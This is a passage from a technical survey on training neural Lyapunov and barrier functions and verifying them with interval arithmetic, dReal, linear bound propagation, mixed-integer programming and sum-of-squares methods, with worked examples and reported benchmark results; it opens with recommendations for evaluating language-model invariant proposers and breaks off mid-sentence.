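3. Check initiation, consecution and safety directly before asking a verifier to find its own proof. Report separately how many candidates are false, true, inductive and sufficient, and how many checks timed out.
4. Compare the system with the verifier alone, with the verifier plus the empty invariant "true", and with a mix of conventional verifiers that has the same number of processors for the same time.
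5. Give the programs gained and lost against each baseline at several time limits. For GPT-5.2 in *Quokka* at 60 seconds, the entry would be "21 gained, at least 50 lost" rather than "681 solved".
6. Report the waiting time, the total processor time, the number of proposals and the cost of the model. Count unsolved programs separately from the average time.
7. Repeat the test at least five times. Report the average run separately from the number of programs solved in any run.
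8. Repeat it on copies with changed names and constants, and on programs written after the model's training data ended.

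## Training neural Lyapunov and barrier functions

Most invariant proposers output a formula. For systems whose state changes continuously, the certificate is usually the trained network itself, as in νTerm. Training sets the parameters of an architecture chosen by the user.

A small example in Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, uses a single neuron, V(x) = tanh(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b), and the system ẋ₁ = −x₂², ẋ₂ = sin x₁. The chain rule gives

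dV/dt = (1 − V²)(−a₁x₂² + a₂ sin x₁)

Larger networks give longer expressions of the same kind, which machine-learning software computes automatically. In continuous time V needs a derivative, so researchers use smooth functions such as tanh. Dawson and colleagues point out that in discrete time V only has to be continuous, so networks may also use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

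The traditional alternative to a neural network is a polynomial, but some systems that converge from every starting state have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Chang and colleagues cite this result as a reason to use networks.

### Turning the conditions into a loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly a candidate violates the conditions. Chang and colleagues sample N states and compute

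(1/N) Σ [ max(−V(xᵢ), 0) + max(dV/dt(xᵢ), 0) ] + V(0)²

Each term in the training loss is zero if the candidate meets the corresponding condition, and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. Gradient descent changes the network's weights to reduce the total loss.

A total penalty of zero does not show that V is a Lyapunov function, because the function V = 0 also scores zero and is positive nowhere. One remedy is to require a margin. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) penalises V unless V(x) ≥ ε‖x‖² and dV/dt ≤ −ε‖x‖², where ε is a small positive number. The margin has to be zero at the equilibrium because V is zero there.

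A margin doesn't help with states that nobody sampled. Consider ẋ = −x + x³, which has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. Runs that start strictly between −1 and 1 converge to 0, and runs that start further out move away. With V(x) = x²,

dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²)

This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1, so it is false that V decreases everywhere in |x| ≤ 1.001 except at 0. But there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 random samples all miss the states where V increases, and the loss is then exactly zero.

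The problem gets worse with more dimensions. If the bad states form a box one tenth as wide as the region in each of six dimensions, the box fills a millionth of the region, and 10,000 random samples have only a 1% chance of hitting it.

### Neural Lyapunov Control

*Neural Lyapunov Control* was the first widely used method to combine this kind of training with a solver. It trains a controller u(x) and a Lyapunov function together:

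1. Start the controller from the LQR solution, a standard linear controller based on a linear approximation of the system near the equilibrium. Start V with random weights.
2. Adjust both by gradient descent on the loss.
3. Ask dReal, a solver for formulas over real numbers, for a state with ‖x‖² ≥ ε at which V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.
4. If dReal returns a state, add it to the samples and go back to step 2. If it reports that none exists, stop.

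The counterexamples are simpler than those for loop invariants. The learner needs no positive or negative labels and no implication pairs, because it can compute the loss at any state. The solver sometimes returns a state that meets only a slightly loosened test for a violation, but this just adds an unnecessary sample.

The query leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium because V and dV/dt both approach zero there, so tiny numerical errors could change their signs. The proof therefore shows that runs reach the neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but not that they converge to it.

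Chang and colleagues report these results (the times are presumably in seconds):

| System | State variables | Training time | Solver time | Radius left out | Radius checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 0.1 | not stated |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

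The formula in the query leaves out a region of radius √ε. For the two-link robot, this is a fifth of the radius checked, which is not negligible. For the robot and the ducted fan, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The results for the two smaller systems are therefore stronger evidence.

Only a level set {x : V(x) ≤ k} inside the checked region counts as a region of attraction. Chang and colleagues report that their regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. Their comparison with polynomial methods is less clear. They say that a polynomial Lyapunov function for the pendulum passed the solver's complete check, but also that many runs escape from its region. If that region is a level set inside the checked region, the two statements contradict each other.

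### Fossil

Abate, Edwards and others extended the loop to more properties and activation functions in two tools, Fossil and Fossil 2.0. Abate describes the properties that Edwards and colleagues cover as finite combinations of reachability, safety and invariance. An example is reaching the target without entering the unsafe set on the way. The loop stays the same for every property, but each property has its own conditions, which determine the loss terms and the solver's query.

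These methods can also train an explicit controller alongside the certificate. The solver then checks one fixed system and does not have to show that every state has a suitable action.

The activation function affects which solver can check the conditions. If each neuron squares its input, V is a polynomial, and for a polynomial system Z3 can in principle settle the conditions even on an unbounded region. Hu and colleagues explain that with tanh or sine, one has to restrict the check to a bounded region and use an interval-based solver such as dReal.

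### Positivity by construction

Training does not have to discover that V is positive. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

where φ is a neural network, x* is the equilibrium, R is a trainable matrix, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both terms are zero at x*. The first is never negative. In the second, RᵀR has no negative eigenvalues, so εI + RᵀR has only positive ones and maps no vector except zero to zero. V is therefore positive everywhere else, whatever weights training produces, and only the decrease condition needs checking.

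The formula has kinks, but Yang and colleagues work in discrete time, where V need not be differentiable. They build the controller in a similar way:

u(x) = clamp(φᵤ(x) − φᵤ(x*) + u*)

Here φᵤ is another network, and "clamp" restricts values to the motor's limits. The controller outputs exactly u* at the equilibrium, so the system stays there.

### Attacks during training, verification at the end

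Calling a solver in every round is slow. Yang and colleagues instead look for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, a method also used to find inputs that fool image classifiers. It starts from random states, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and projects it back into the region if it leaves.

In the example ẋ = −x + x³ with |x| ≤ 1.001, suppose the search moves x in the direction that increases dV/dt. If it starts with |x| above 0.707, it reaches the edge of the region, where dV/dt is positive. About 29% of random starts meet this condition, so a search with ten random starts finds the violation with a probability of about 97%. A search that starts at 0.5 moves towards 0 and gets stuck. This method is therefore much better than random sampling, but failing to find a counterexample still doesn't prove that none exists.

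Yang and colleagues also demand less of V. They choose a box B and a level ρ, and claim as the region of attraction only the states in B with V(x) < ρ. Every state x in B, with successor x′, must then satisfy one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the claimed region;
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is still in B, where κ is a small positive constant.

Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box. Yang and colleagues found that, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, attacks always produced counterexamples to this stricter requirement.

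The claimed region may also touch the sides of the box. For example, let x′ = 0.9x in the plane, let V(x) = x₁² + x₂², and let B be the square with |xᵢ| ≤ 1. The whole square qualifies and has area 4, while the largest level set inside it is a disc of area 3.14.

The training loss also penalises V(x)/ρ above 1 at selected states, which pushes the region outwards to include them. Another term keeps the networks' weights small, so that V changes more slowly and is easier to verify. After training, α,β-CROWN, a verifier for neural networks, checks the conditions over the whole box. If the check fails, the software lowers ρ until it succeeds, so an imperfect candidate may still certify a smaller region.

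| System | What the controller measures | Dimensions | V | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | network | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | full state | 2 | network | 39 s |
| Drone in a plane | full state | 6 | quadratic | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | quadratic | 94 s |
| Drone in a plane | six lidar distances | 8 | quadratic | 8.9 h |

In the last two rows, a second network, alongside the controller, estimates the state from the measurements. The certificate must cover the estimation error as well as the state, which doubles the number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues describe these as the first formally verified neural controllers that work from partial measurements. The pendulum's torque limit is a third of the largest torque that gravity exerts, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 19° of upright or of hanging straight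 down.

For the pendulum and the vehicle with full measurements, the certified regions strictly contain those of three earlier methods. The boxes were ±12 in each variable for the pendulum and ±3 for the vehicle. The lidar drone's box is much smaller and covers only heights within 0.1 m of the target. Yang and colleagues plot the certified regions but don't give their volumes, so it is hard to judge how useful the eight-dimensional drone result is.

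### Whether the Lyapunov function should be a network

The three hardest systems in the table used a quadratic V, so their neural networks were in the controller and the estimator. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) tested whether a neural V is better, using the pendulum and the vehicle.

Their most successful design, PLNet, uses

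V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where G is a network whose construction guarantees that

μ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ ν‖x − y‖

for any states x and y. The lower bound makes V positive away from zero. Together the bounds also prevent very elongated level sets, since the set {x : V(x) ≤ k} contains a disc of radius √(2k)/ν and fits inside one of radius √(2k)/μ. This matters because the certified level set has to fit inside a square, and a long, thin one would reach the sides while covering little area.

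They first certified each candidate on the square used for training, then checked larger and larger rings around it, without retraining, until a check failed. The average certified areas over five runs were:

| V | Pendulum | Pendulum, expanded | Vehicle | Vehicle, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Ordinary network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
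| Ordinary network, made positive by construction | 24.5 | 112.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

In all four columns, a quadratic function beat every neural design except PLNet, including two convex designs not shown here. It also beat PLNet on the vehicle's expanded region and was the fastest on both systems. Making the ordinary network positive by construction removed a check but did not increase the average area, and results varied too much across the five runs to show that it reduced the area. PLNet's advantage probably comes from the shape of its level sets, since decreasing ν from 2 to 1 enlarged the certified regions further in a single-run test.

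Another way to get large regions is to train V towards the exact region of attraction. Zubov's method looks for a function W that is zero at the equilibrium and satisfies

dW/dt = −ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

where ψ is positive everywhere else. Under suitable conditions, W stays below 1 inside the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its boundary. For ẋ = −x + x³, W(x) = x² works with ψ(x) = 2x², and it reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1. For harder systems one can estimate W at a state by simulating a run from there, which gives the network a target value. The trained network is only an approximation, so it still needs verification. Ledesma Martin and Pauli credit a two-stage method by Li and colleagues, which combines Zubov-based training with a scalable verifier, with less conservative certified regions.

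### Barrier functions

A barrier function h needs different loss terms. Following the general recipe in Dawson and colleagues, one averages the violations of each condition over the samples:

- max(h(x), 0) at starting states;
- max(ε − h(x), 0) at unsafe states, with a small margin ε;
- max(dh/dt + γh(x), 0) throughout the region, where γ is a positive constant.

The first two terms don't involve the system's motion. Unlike V, h can't be positive by construction, because its sign has to fit the given starting and unsafe sets. In a spacecraft example from Dawson and colleagues, a satellite must stay close enough to a target to observe it but far enough away to avoid a collision, so unsafe states lie on both sides of the safe ones.

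The last term is stricter than safety requires. An example is the earlier system ẋ = −x + x³, with starting states |x| ≤ 0.5, unsafe states |x| ≥ 2 and h(x) = x² − 0.5. On the boundary, where x² = 0.5, dh/dt is −0.5, so no run that starts inside can cross it. But at x = 1.5, dh/dt is about 5.6 and h is positive, so the last term penalises h for every choice of γ. The penalty is a false alarm, because no run from the starting states reaches x = 1.5.

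Checking dh/dt < 0 only where h(x) = 0 avoids the false alarm. The inequality must be strict, as the earlier example with x³ showed. Restricting the check to the boundary makes training harder, because random samples almost never lie exactly on the boundary, and it moves whenever the weights change. A practical compromise is to penalise violations in a thin band around the boundary.

If the boundary is closed and bounded and dh/dt is negative everywhere on it, then dh/dt stays below some fixed negative number there. In this respect, verification is easier than for Lyapunov methods, which leave out a ball around the equilibrium because the margin shrinks to zero near it.

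### Systems that switch

Some systems switch between several modes of motion, as a car does when it changes gear. Such a system can be unstable even if each mode is stable on its own. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026) gives an example with two linear modes that each spiral in to zero, along differently stretched ellipses. If the system switches at the worst moments, its distance from zero grows by about 13% every quarter turn.

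Huang and colleagues train one function Vᵢ for each mode i. Each Vᵢ must decrease while its mode is active, and Vⱼ(x) must be less than Vᵢ(x) wherever the system can switch from mode i to mode j. A loss term penalises violations of the switching condition, and dReal searches for counterexamples to both conditions. The method found suitable functions when they allowed the two linear modes to switch only in certain small areas.

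Their theorem claims too much, however. It says that if these conditions hold in a region, every run that starts there converges, but it does not require the run to stay in the region. One of their nonlinear examples shows the problem. Its first mode is

ṡ = −s + 2s²v, v̇ = −v

on the disc of radius 3. From s = 1, v = 1 the solution is s = eᵗ, v = e⁻ᵗ. It never enters the area where the system may leave this mode, and s grows without limit. The solver's answer may still be correct, since V can decrease until the run leaves the disc. The missing step is to restrict the claim to states whose runs cannot leave.

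### Controllers learned from data

All these methods need the system's equations. Hu and colleagues assume that the user knows which terms may appear in them but not the coefficients. Suppose ẋ = ax + bx³, and measurements give ẋ = 0 at x = 1 and ẋ = 6 at x = 2. Then a + b = 0 and 2a + 8b = 6, so a = −1 and b = 1. With enough varied and exact measurements, the same calculation finds the coefficients of larger systems, and training can proceed as usual. For noisy measurements, Hu and colleagues derive conditions that must hold for every model consistent with the data.

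The paper also tries to prove convergence inside the ball that the solver leaves out. It approximates the controlled system there by a linear one, finds a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear system, and uses a bound on the original system's second derivatives to show that the approximation error is small enough. This would show that runs that reach the ball also converge to the equilibrium.

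The calculation as described is not a proof, because the bound is only the largest value found at sampled states. It also takes the bound only inside the ball but applies it farther out. For ẋ = −x + x³ and a ball of radius 0.1, the formula implies that x² decreases wherever 0 < |x| < 3.3, but x² decreases only where 0 < |x| < 1. A guaranteed bound over the larger region, for example from interval arithmetic, would fix both problems.

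## Checking an inequality at every point of a continuous region

Training tests a candidate Lyapunov or barrier function V at finitely many states, but V must satisfy its conditions at infinitely many. A verifier can check infinitely many states at once by calculating with whole ranges of them. For example, it can cover a bounded region with finitely many boxes and prove that dV/dt is negative at every state in each box.

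### Interval arithmetic and splitting

Take ẋ = −x + x³ again, with V(x) = x². Then

dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that must contain it. Suppose x lies in [a, b], with 0 ≤ a < b. The first term is then at most −2a² and the second at most 2b⁴, so

dV/dt ≤ −2a² + 2b⁴

for every x in the box. On three boxes this gives:

| Box | Upper bound on dV/dt |
|---|---|
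| [0.5, 0.8] | 0.32 |
| [0.5, 0.65] | −0.14 |
| [0.65, 0.8] | −0.03 |

The first bound is positive and proves nothing, although the largest value of dV/dt on that box is −0.375. The bound is loose because it uses x = 0.5 in one term and x = 0.8 in the other, and no single state has both values. In a shorter box the two values are closer together and the bound is tighter, so splitting at 0.65 is enough for a proof. Most of the verifiers below use this method, called branch and bound. They compute a bound on each box, split the boxes where the bound is inconclusive, and repeat.

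Splitting fails at the equilibrium because one box always contains 0, and the bound on any box [0, h] is 2h⁴, which is positive however small h is. If we leave out the states below 0.01, six boxes with endpoints 0.01, 0.099, 0.31, 0.55, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.9 are enough to prove that V decreases. The negative states follow by symmetry.

The number of boxes mainly determines how much computation the check takes. If a proof needs ten divisions along each axis, it needs ten boxes in one dimension and a million in six. Splitting only where a bound fails can avoid most of these, but the worst-case number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

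### Delta-complete solving

dReal, the solver that Chang and colleagues used in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, works with interval bounds of this kind. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, set out what such a solver can guarantee. The user picks a small positive number δ and asks whether some state in a bounded region violates the certificate. The solver gives one of two answers:

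- "Unsat" means that no state in the region solves the query.
- "Delta-sat" means that some state solves a loosened query, in which every equation f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ.

An extra variable turns an inequality into an equation. The query "dV/dt ≥ 0" becomes "dV/dt − v = 0 for some v ≥ 0", so the loosened version is satisfied by any state with dV/dt ≥ −δ.

The answer "unsat" is exact, even though the solver calculates with rounded numbers. The solver discards part of a box only when interval bounds rule out every solution there. For example, given the equation x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4], it can discard the half with y in [2, 4], because x − y² is at most −2 there. If it discards everything, no solution exists. If it reaches a box below a preset size and cannot discard it, it stops and answers "delta-sat".

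All the imprecision therefore affects "delta-sat" alone. Since the query describes a violation, an unjustified "delta-sat" can reject a good certificate, but it cannot accept a bad one. (This protection is lost if the user also loosens the certificate's own conditions, or if the software rounds its bounds in the wrong direction.)

Suppose we ask the solver for a violation on [0.01, 0.8], where the largest value of dV/dt is about −0.0002. With δ = 0.001, the loosened query has a solution although the original does not, so the solver may answer either "delta-sat" or "unsat". With δ = 0.0001, neither query has a solution, so the solver must answer "unsat". Gao and colleagues suggest that someone proving a theorem try again with a smaller δ after a "delta-sat". A smaller δ cannot help on a region that includes the equilibrium, because dV/dt = 0 there, which satisfies even the original query.

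Their proof that a solver can always reach one of the two answers uses a grid instead of boxes. For a single equation f(x) = 0 it goes as follows:

1. Choose a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any state and the nearest grid point.
2. Compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If some computed value is smaller than δ/2 in size, the true value there is below 5δ/8, so the loosened query has a solution.
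4. Otherwise f is at least 3δ/8 in size at every grid point, and so more than δ/8 at every state. The original query has no solution.

Step 1 requires a known limit on how fast f can change. Such a limit is computable on a bounded region for polynomials, sin, exp, absolute values, minima, maxima, and combinations of these, which include most neural networks. It is also computable for solutions of well-behaved differential equations.

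No algorithm can settle every query that contains the sine function without δ. Allowing δ makes the problem solvable on bounded regions, but it is still NP-complete for formulas built from addition, multiplication, exp and sin. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

### Bounding with straight lines

An interval bound discards the relation between a term and x. Linear bound propagation keeps part of it by bounding each term with a straight line. On [0.5, 0.8], a tangent bounds the first term of dV/dt and a chord bounds the second:

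- −2x² ≤ 0.845 − 2.6x
- 2x⁴ ≤ 2.314x − 1.032

Their sum is −0.187 − 0.286x. Its maximum on the box is −0.33, at x = 0.5, so the proof succeeds without a split. The interval bound on the same box was +0.32.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang and colleagues used for their controllers, applies this idea to whole networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the steps. The verifier writes the condition as a graph of simple operations and works backwards from the output. At each nonlinear operation it substitutes a line that lies above or below it, whichever keeps the overall bound valid, until only the inputs remain. A linear function takes its extreme values at the corners of a box, so the last step is easy.

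The operations include ReLU, tanh, sin, exp, division and multiplication. If the input of a ReLU lies in [−1, 3], for instance, the output is at least 0 and at most 0.75(x + 1). The upper line is loose in the middle, since at x = 0 it gives 0.75 and the true output is 0. After a split at 0, ReLU is a straight line on each side and the bounds are exact. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ b, the starting point is (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

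xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

Three similar inequalities use the other ends of the ranges. They are known as McCormick bounds.

α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries to prove the inequality with a single bound over the whole box. If that bound fails, it starts splitting the box. It can split the longest side or the side along which the linear bound changes most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out before α,β-CROWN finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

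In continuous time the condition also contains ∇V, a product of derivative matrices, one per layer. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds these products with McCormick inequalities. It replaces the system's equations with a linear approximation with a guaranteed error bound, and divides the region into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of boxes. The same calculation with the bounds reversed can prove that a candidate is wrong.

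They compared their method with dReal on six systems, giving both the same trained tanh networks:

| Neurons per layer | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not available |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not available |

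Linear bounds were more than 300 times as fast as dReal where both finished. Part of this advantage comes from the graphics processor, which dReal does not use, although the one in the test was a modest GTX 1060. In the table, checking each region took about a millisecond for a network with two layers of 64 neurons and 16 milliseconds for the largest network. The number of regions depended far more on the system, which is why networks of the same size took anywhere from 2 seconds to 36 minutes.

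Dimension seems to be the harder limit. Yang and colleagues needed 8.9 hours for their eight-dimensional drone, although its controller and estimator each had only two layers of eight neurons. They describe the dimensions their method can handle as moderate.

A run can also leave the checked box through its sides. To rule this out, Li and colleagues require that the system's velocity not point out of the box wherever the claimed region of attraction meets the sides. The formula in Vertovec and colleagues has no such condition. For example, if ẋ = 1 on the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the box contains no unsafe states, the constant function 1 passes their check (their barrier functions are positive on the safe side), yet every run leaves the box. Their proofs therefore cover only runs that stay in the box, unless the safe set stays away from the box's sides.

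### Piecewise-linear networks and polynomials

The verifiers described so far accept almost any common function, but their bounds are approximate. For two narrower classes of functions, exact algebra can replace the approximation.

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces. Mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, represents the choice of piece with variables that can only be 0 or 1. For y = max(x, 0) with x between −1 and 3, the constraints are

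- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x
- y ≤ 3z
- y ≤ x + (1 − z)

where z is 0 or 1. If z = 1, they force y = x, and if z = 0, they force y = 0. The solver then searches for the largest violation of the certificate's condition. If the largest possible value is negative, the condition holds everywhere in the region.

This encoding represents the network exactly, so any approximation comes from the system's equations, which must also be piecewise linear. If they contain a sine, the user has to replace it with linear pieces and allow for the error. Solving time depends mainly on how many neurons have inputs that can change sign in the region, because each of these needs its own z. With 40 of them, there are up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of z values, about a trillion, though a good solver skips most.

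Yang and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with DITL, an earlier system that uses mixed-integer programming, on candidates that DITL had trained. Both took between 8 and 13 seconds on two two-dimensional systems, a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. On a four-dimensional cart-pole, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and DITL took 448. On a six-dimensional aircraft, α,β-CROWN took 217 seconds and DITL took 1,935, but neither run covered the whole intended region, so neither completed the proof and these times show only relative speed.

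For polynomials, one can instead look for a sum of squares. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and a modified version of this argument works on a bounded region. In the running system, for any r below 1,

−dV/dt = 2(1 − r²)x² + 2x²(r² − x²)

The first term is positive unless x = 0, and the second is non-negative whenever |x| ≤ r. Setting r = 0.9 proves in one line that dV/dt ≤ −0.38x² for every |x| ≤ 0.9, without dividing the region into boxes. The proof covers the states next to the equilibrium, where interval bounds fail. A proof assistant such as Lean can check the identity by expanding both sides.

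To find such expressions automatically, one writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists products of the variables, and searches for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. This search is a semidefinite program, for which efficient algorithms exist. Q has one row and one column for each product in z. A polynomial of degree 6 needs products up to degree 3, and there are 10 of these for two variables and 165 for eight. For a fixed degree, the size of Q therefore grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but it rises steeply if the proof needs a higher degree.

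The method can fail on a true inequality, because some non-negative polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y², are not sums of squares. A more practical restriction is that the system and the certificate must be polynomial, which rules out tanh networks. Yang and colleagues point out that it also rules out their drone's lidar, whose readings involve division by a cosine and a cut-off at five metres. Even polynomial systems may need complicated certificates. One benchmark in Vertovec and colleagues has only two variables and quadratic equations, yet earlier work reported that methods of this type find no barrier function for it below degree 6.

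### Proving convergence next to the equilibrium

Near the equilibrium, linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds but still don't complete the proof. If a verifier bounds the two terms of dV/dt separately on [0, h], the best linear bounds reduce the upper bound on dV/dt from 2h⁴ to h⁶/2, which is still positive. Other bounding methods can fail in the same way, because dV/dt is zero at the equilibrium and even a small positive error in the bound there makes the proof fail.

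Some certificates avoid this problem if the verifier splits the region in the right place. For the discrete-time system x′ = x/2 with V(x) = |x|, the change in V on [0, h] is −x/2, which is linear, so the verifier can represent it exactly. On [−h, h] the verifier has to bound a kink, and the best linear bound is h/2. Yang and colleagues therefore changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium.

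In continuous time, the usual response is to leave some states out. Chang and colleagues left out a ball. Li and colleagues leave out a level set instead and require

dV/dt ≤ −κV(x) wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂

with κ positive. If no run can leave through the sides of the box, every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and never leaves it again. A ball does not offer this guarantee, since a run may enter it and come out on the other side. But the theorem still does not show that runs converge to the equilibrium. Li and colleagues say that it "essentially" certifies a region of attraction because the inner set is small in practice.

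A classical argument about linear approximations can supply the missing part. Place the equilibrium at 0 and write the system as

ẋ = Ax + g(x)

where A is the matrix of derivatives at 0 and g is the remainder. If the linear system ẋ = Ax converges to 0, one can choose a matrix Q with only positive eigenvalues and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P, which then has only positive eigenvalues too. For W(x) = xᵀPx, the rate of change is

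dW/dt = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x)

Now suppose that ‖g(x)‖ ≤ r‖x‖ in some ball around 0. Let q be the smallest eigenvalue of Q and p the largest eigenvalue of P. Then

dW/dt ≤ −(q − 2rp)‖x‖²

and W decreases everywhere in the ball except at 0, provided that r < q/(2p).

The remaining task is to prove the bound on g. Since g(0) = 0, it is enough to show that the matrix of derivatives of g has norm at most r throughout the ball. Interval arithmetic or dReal can check this inequality because the derivatives are close to zero near the equilibrium while r is a fixed positive number, so the verifier no longer has to compare two quantities that both go to zero there.

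In the running system, A = −1 and g(x) = x³. Choosing Q = 2 gives P = 1, so W is the same as V, and r must be below 1. The derivative of g is 3x², which is at most 0.75 on |x| ≤ 0.5. Therefore dV/dt ≤ −0.5x² on that interval, which proves the inequality around the equilibrium. Plain interval arithmetic proves it on the three remaining boxes, [0.5, 0.7], [0.7, 0.83] and [0.83, 0.9]. By symmetry, the same holds for negative x, so every run that starts in |x| ≤ 0.9 converges to 0.

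This proof avoids both flaws in Hu and colleagues' version of the argument because the interval bound holds at every state in the ball, and the proof applies the bound only to those states.

If V is a neural network, W is usually a different function, and the verifier has to connect the two. One picks a level c for which the set W ≤ c lies inside the ball, then checks that V(x) ≤ c₁ implies W(x) ≤ c. V decreases along each run until the run enters the set V ≤ c₁, and from there W guarantees convergence.

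The repair works only if the linear part converges by itself. For ẋ = −x³, the linear part A is zero, so the argument doesn't apply, although V(x) = x² still proves convergence because dV/dt = −2x⁴. A sum-of-squares proof handles this case directly.

### Systems with disturbances and random steps

Real systems also respond to wind, friction and sensor errors that their equations leave out. If the only known fact about a disturbance w is a limit on its size, a verifier can treat w as an extra coordinate of the box. Li and colleagues give a condition for discrete time,

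V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where x′ is the next state and ψ(w) never exceeds ν. If this holds wherever V(x) ≤ ρ, and ν/κ ≤ ρ, then V never rises above ρ. (The next state must also stay in the box.) For x′ = x/2 + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, V(x) = |x| satisfies the condition with κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1. A run that starts within 0.2 of zero therefore stays within 0.2, whatever the disturbance does. Each disturbance adds a dimension to the search.

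A worst-case condition is too strict for some random systems. Suppose that at each step

- x′ = x/2 with probability 2/3
- x′ = 3x/2 with probability 1/3

The function V(x) = |x| rises in a third of all steps, so no worst-case proof can use it, but on average each step reduces it to 5/6 of its value. A certificate based on this average requires only that the expected value of V does not rise. If V is also never negative and is at least M on the unsafe states, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(x₀)/M, where x₀ is the starting state. For example, if this system starts at x = 1 and every state with |x| ≥ 8 is unsafe, the probability is at most 1/8.

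If the condition also requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount on average until the run reaches a target, V is the continuous counterpart of the ranking supermartingales that Abate describes for programs. If runs also cannot leave the checked region, they reach the target with probability 1.

A verifier can use a grid and a Lipschitz constant to check an expected decrease at every state. Let D(x) be the expected decrease in V from state x, and suppose D has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, and D is greater than Lτ at every grid point, then D is positive everywhere.

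In the example, D(x) = |x|/6. Suppose we want to show that D is positive from x = 1 to x = 8. V has Lipschitz constant 1, and the expected value of V after a step has Lipschitz constant 5/6, so the simplest bound on the Lipschitz constant of D is their sum, L = 11/6. If the grid points are 1.05, 1.15 and so on up to 7.95, every state lies within τ = 0.05 of one, and Lτ is about 0.09. The smallest value of D on the grid is 0.175, which is greater than Lτ, so checking these 70 points proves that D is positive on the whole interval.

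The true Lipschitz constant of D is 1/6, however, and with that value checking one point would be enough. At x = 4.5, D is 0.75, which is greater than Lτ = 3.5/6, or about 0.58. The simplest bound is too large, and intervals are loose, because both treat the values of V before and after the step as unrelated.

A common bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant multiplies together one norm for each layer, and it can exceed the true constant. For example, if a network has two neurons that both compute max(x, 0) and outputs their difference, the output is always zero and the true constant is 0, but the product of the two layers' norms is 2. Networks with large or partly cancelling weights may therefore need a very fine grid. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with dimension, so 70 points per axis means 343,000 points in three dimensions and about 118 billion in six.

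In exchange, a grid works for any function with a known Lipschitz constant, and the verifier only has to evaluate D at single states. If the random part takes finitely many values, D is a weighted sum. If it varies continuously, the verifier can divide its range into cells, multiply the probability of each cell by an upper bound on V there, and add the results to get an upper bound on the expected value of V. Verifiers can also replace the Lipschitz constant with tighter bounds on each box. Vertovec and colleagues note that earlier work had applied linear bound propagation to barrier functions for random systems in discrete time.

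## Certificates written as formulas by language models and proved in Lean

Many of the checks above are expensive because a neural certificate has thousands of weights, and the verifier has to bound their combined effect box by box. A certificate can also be a short formula. Consider the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂

Every run converges to zero, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that the system has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A logarithm solves the problem. For V(x) = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂²,

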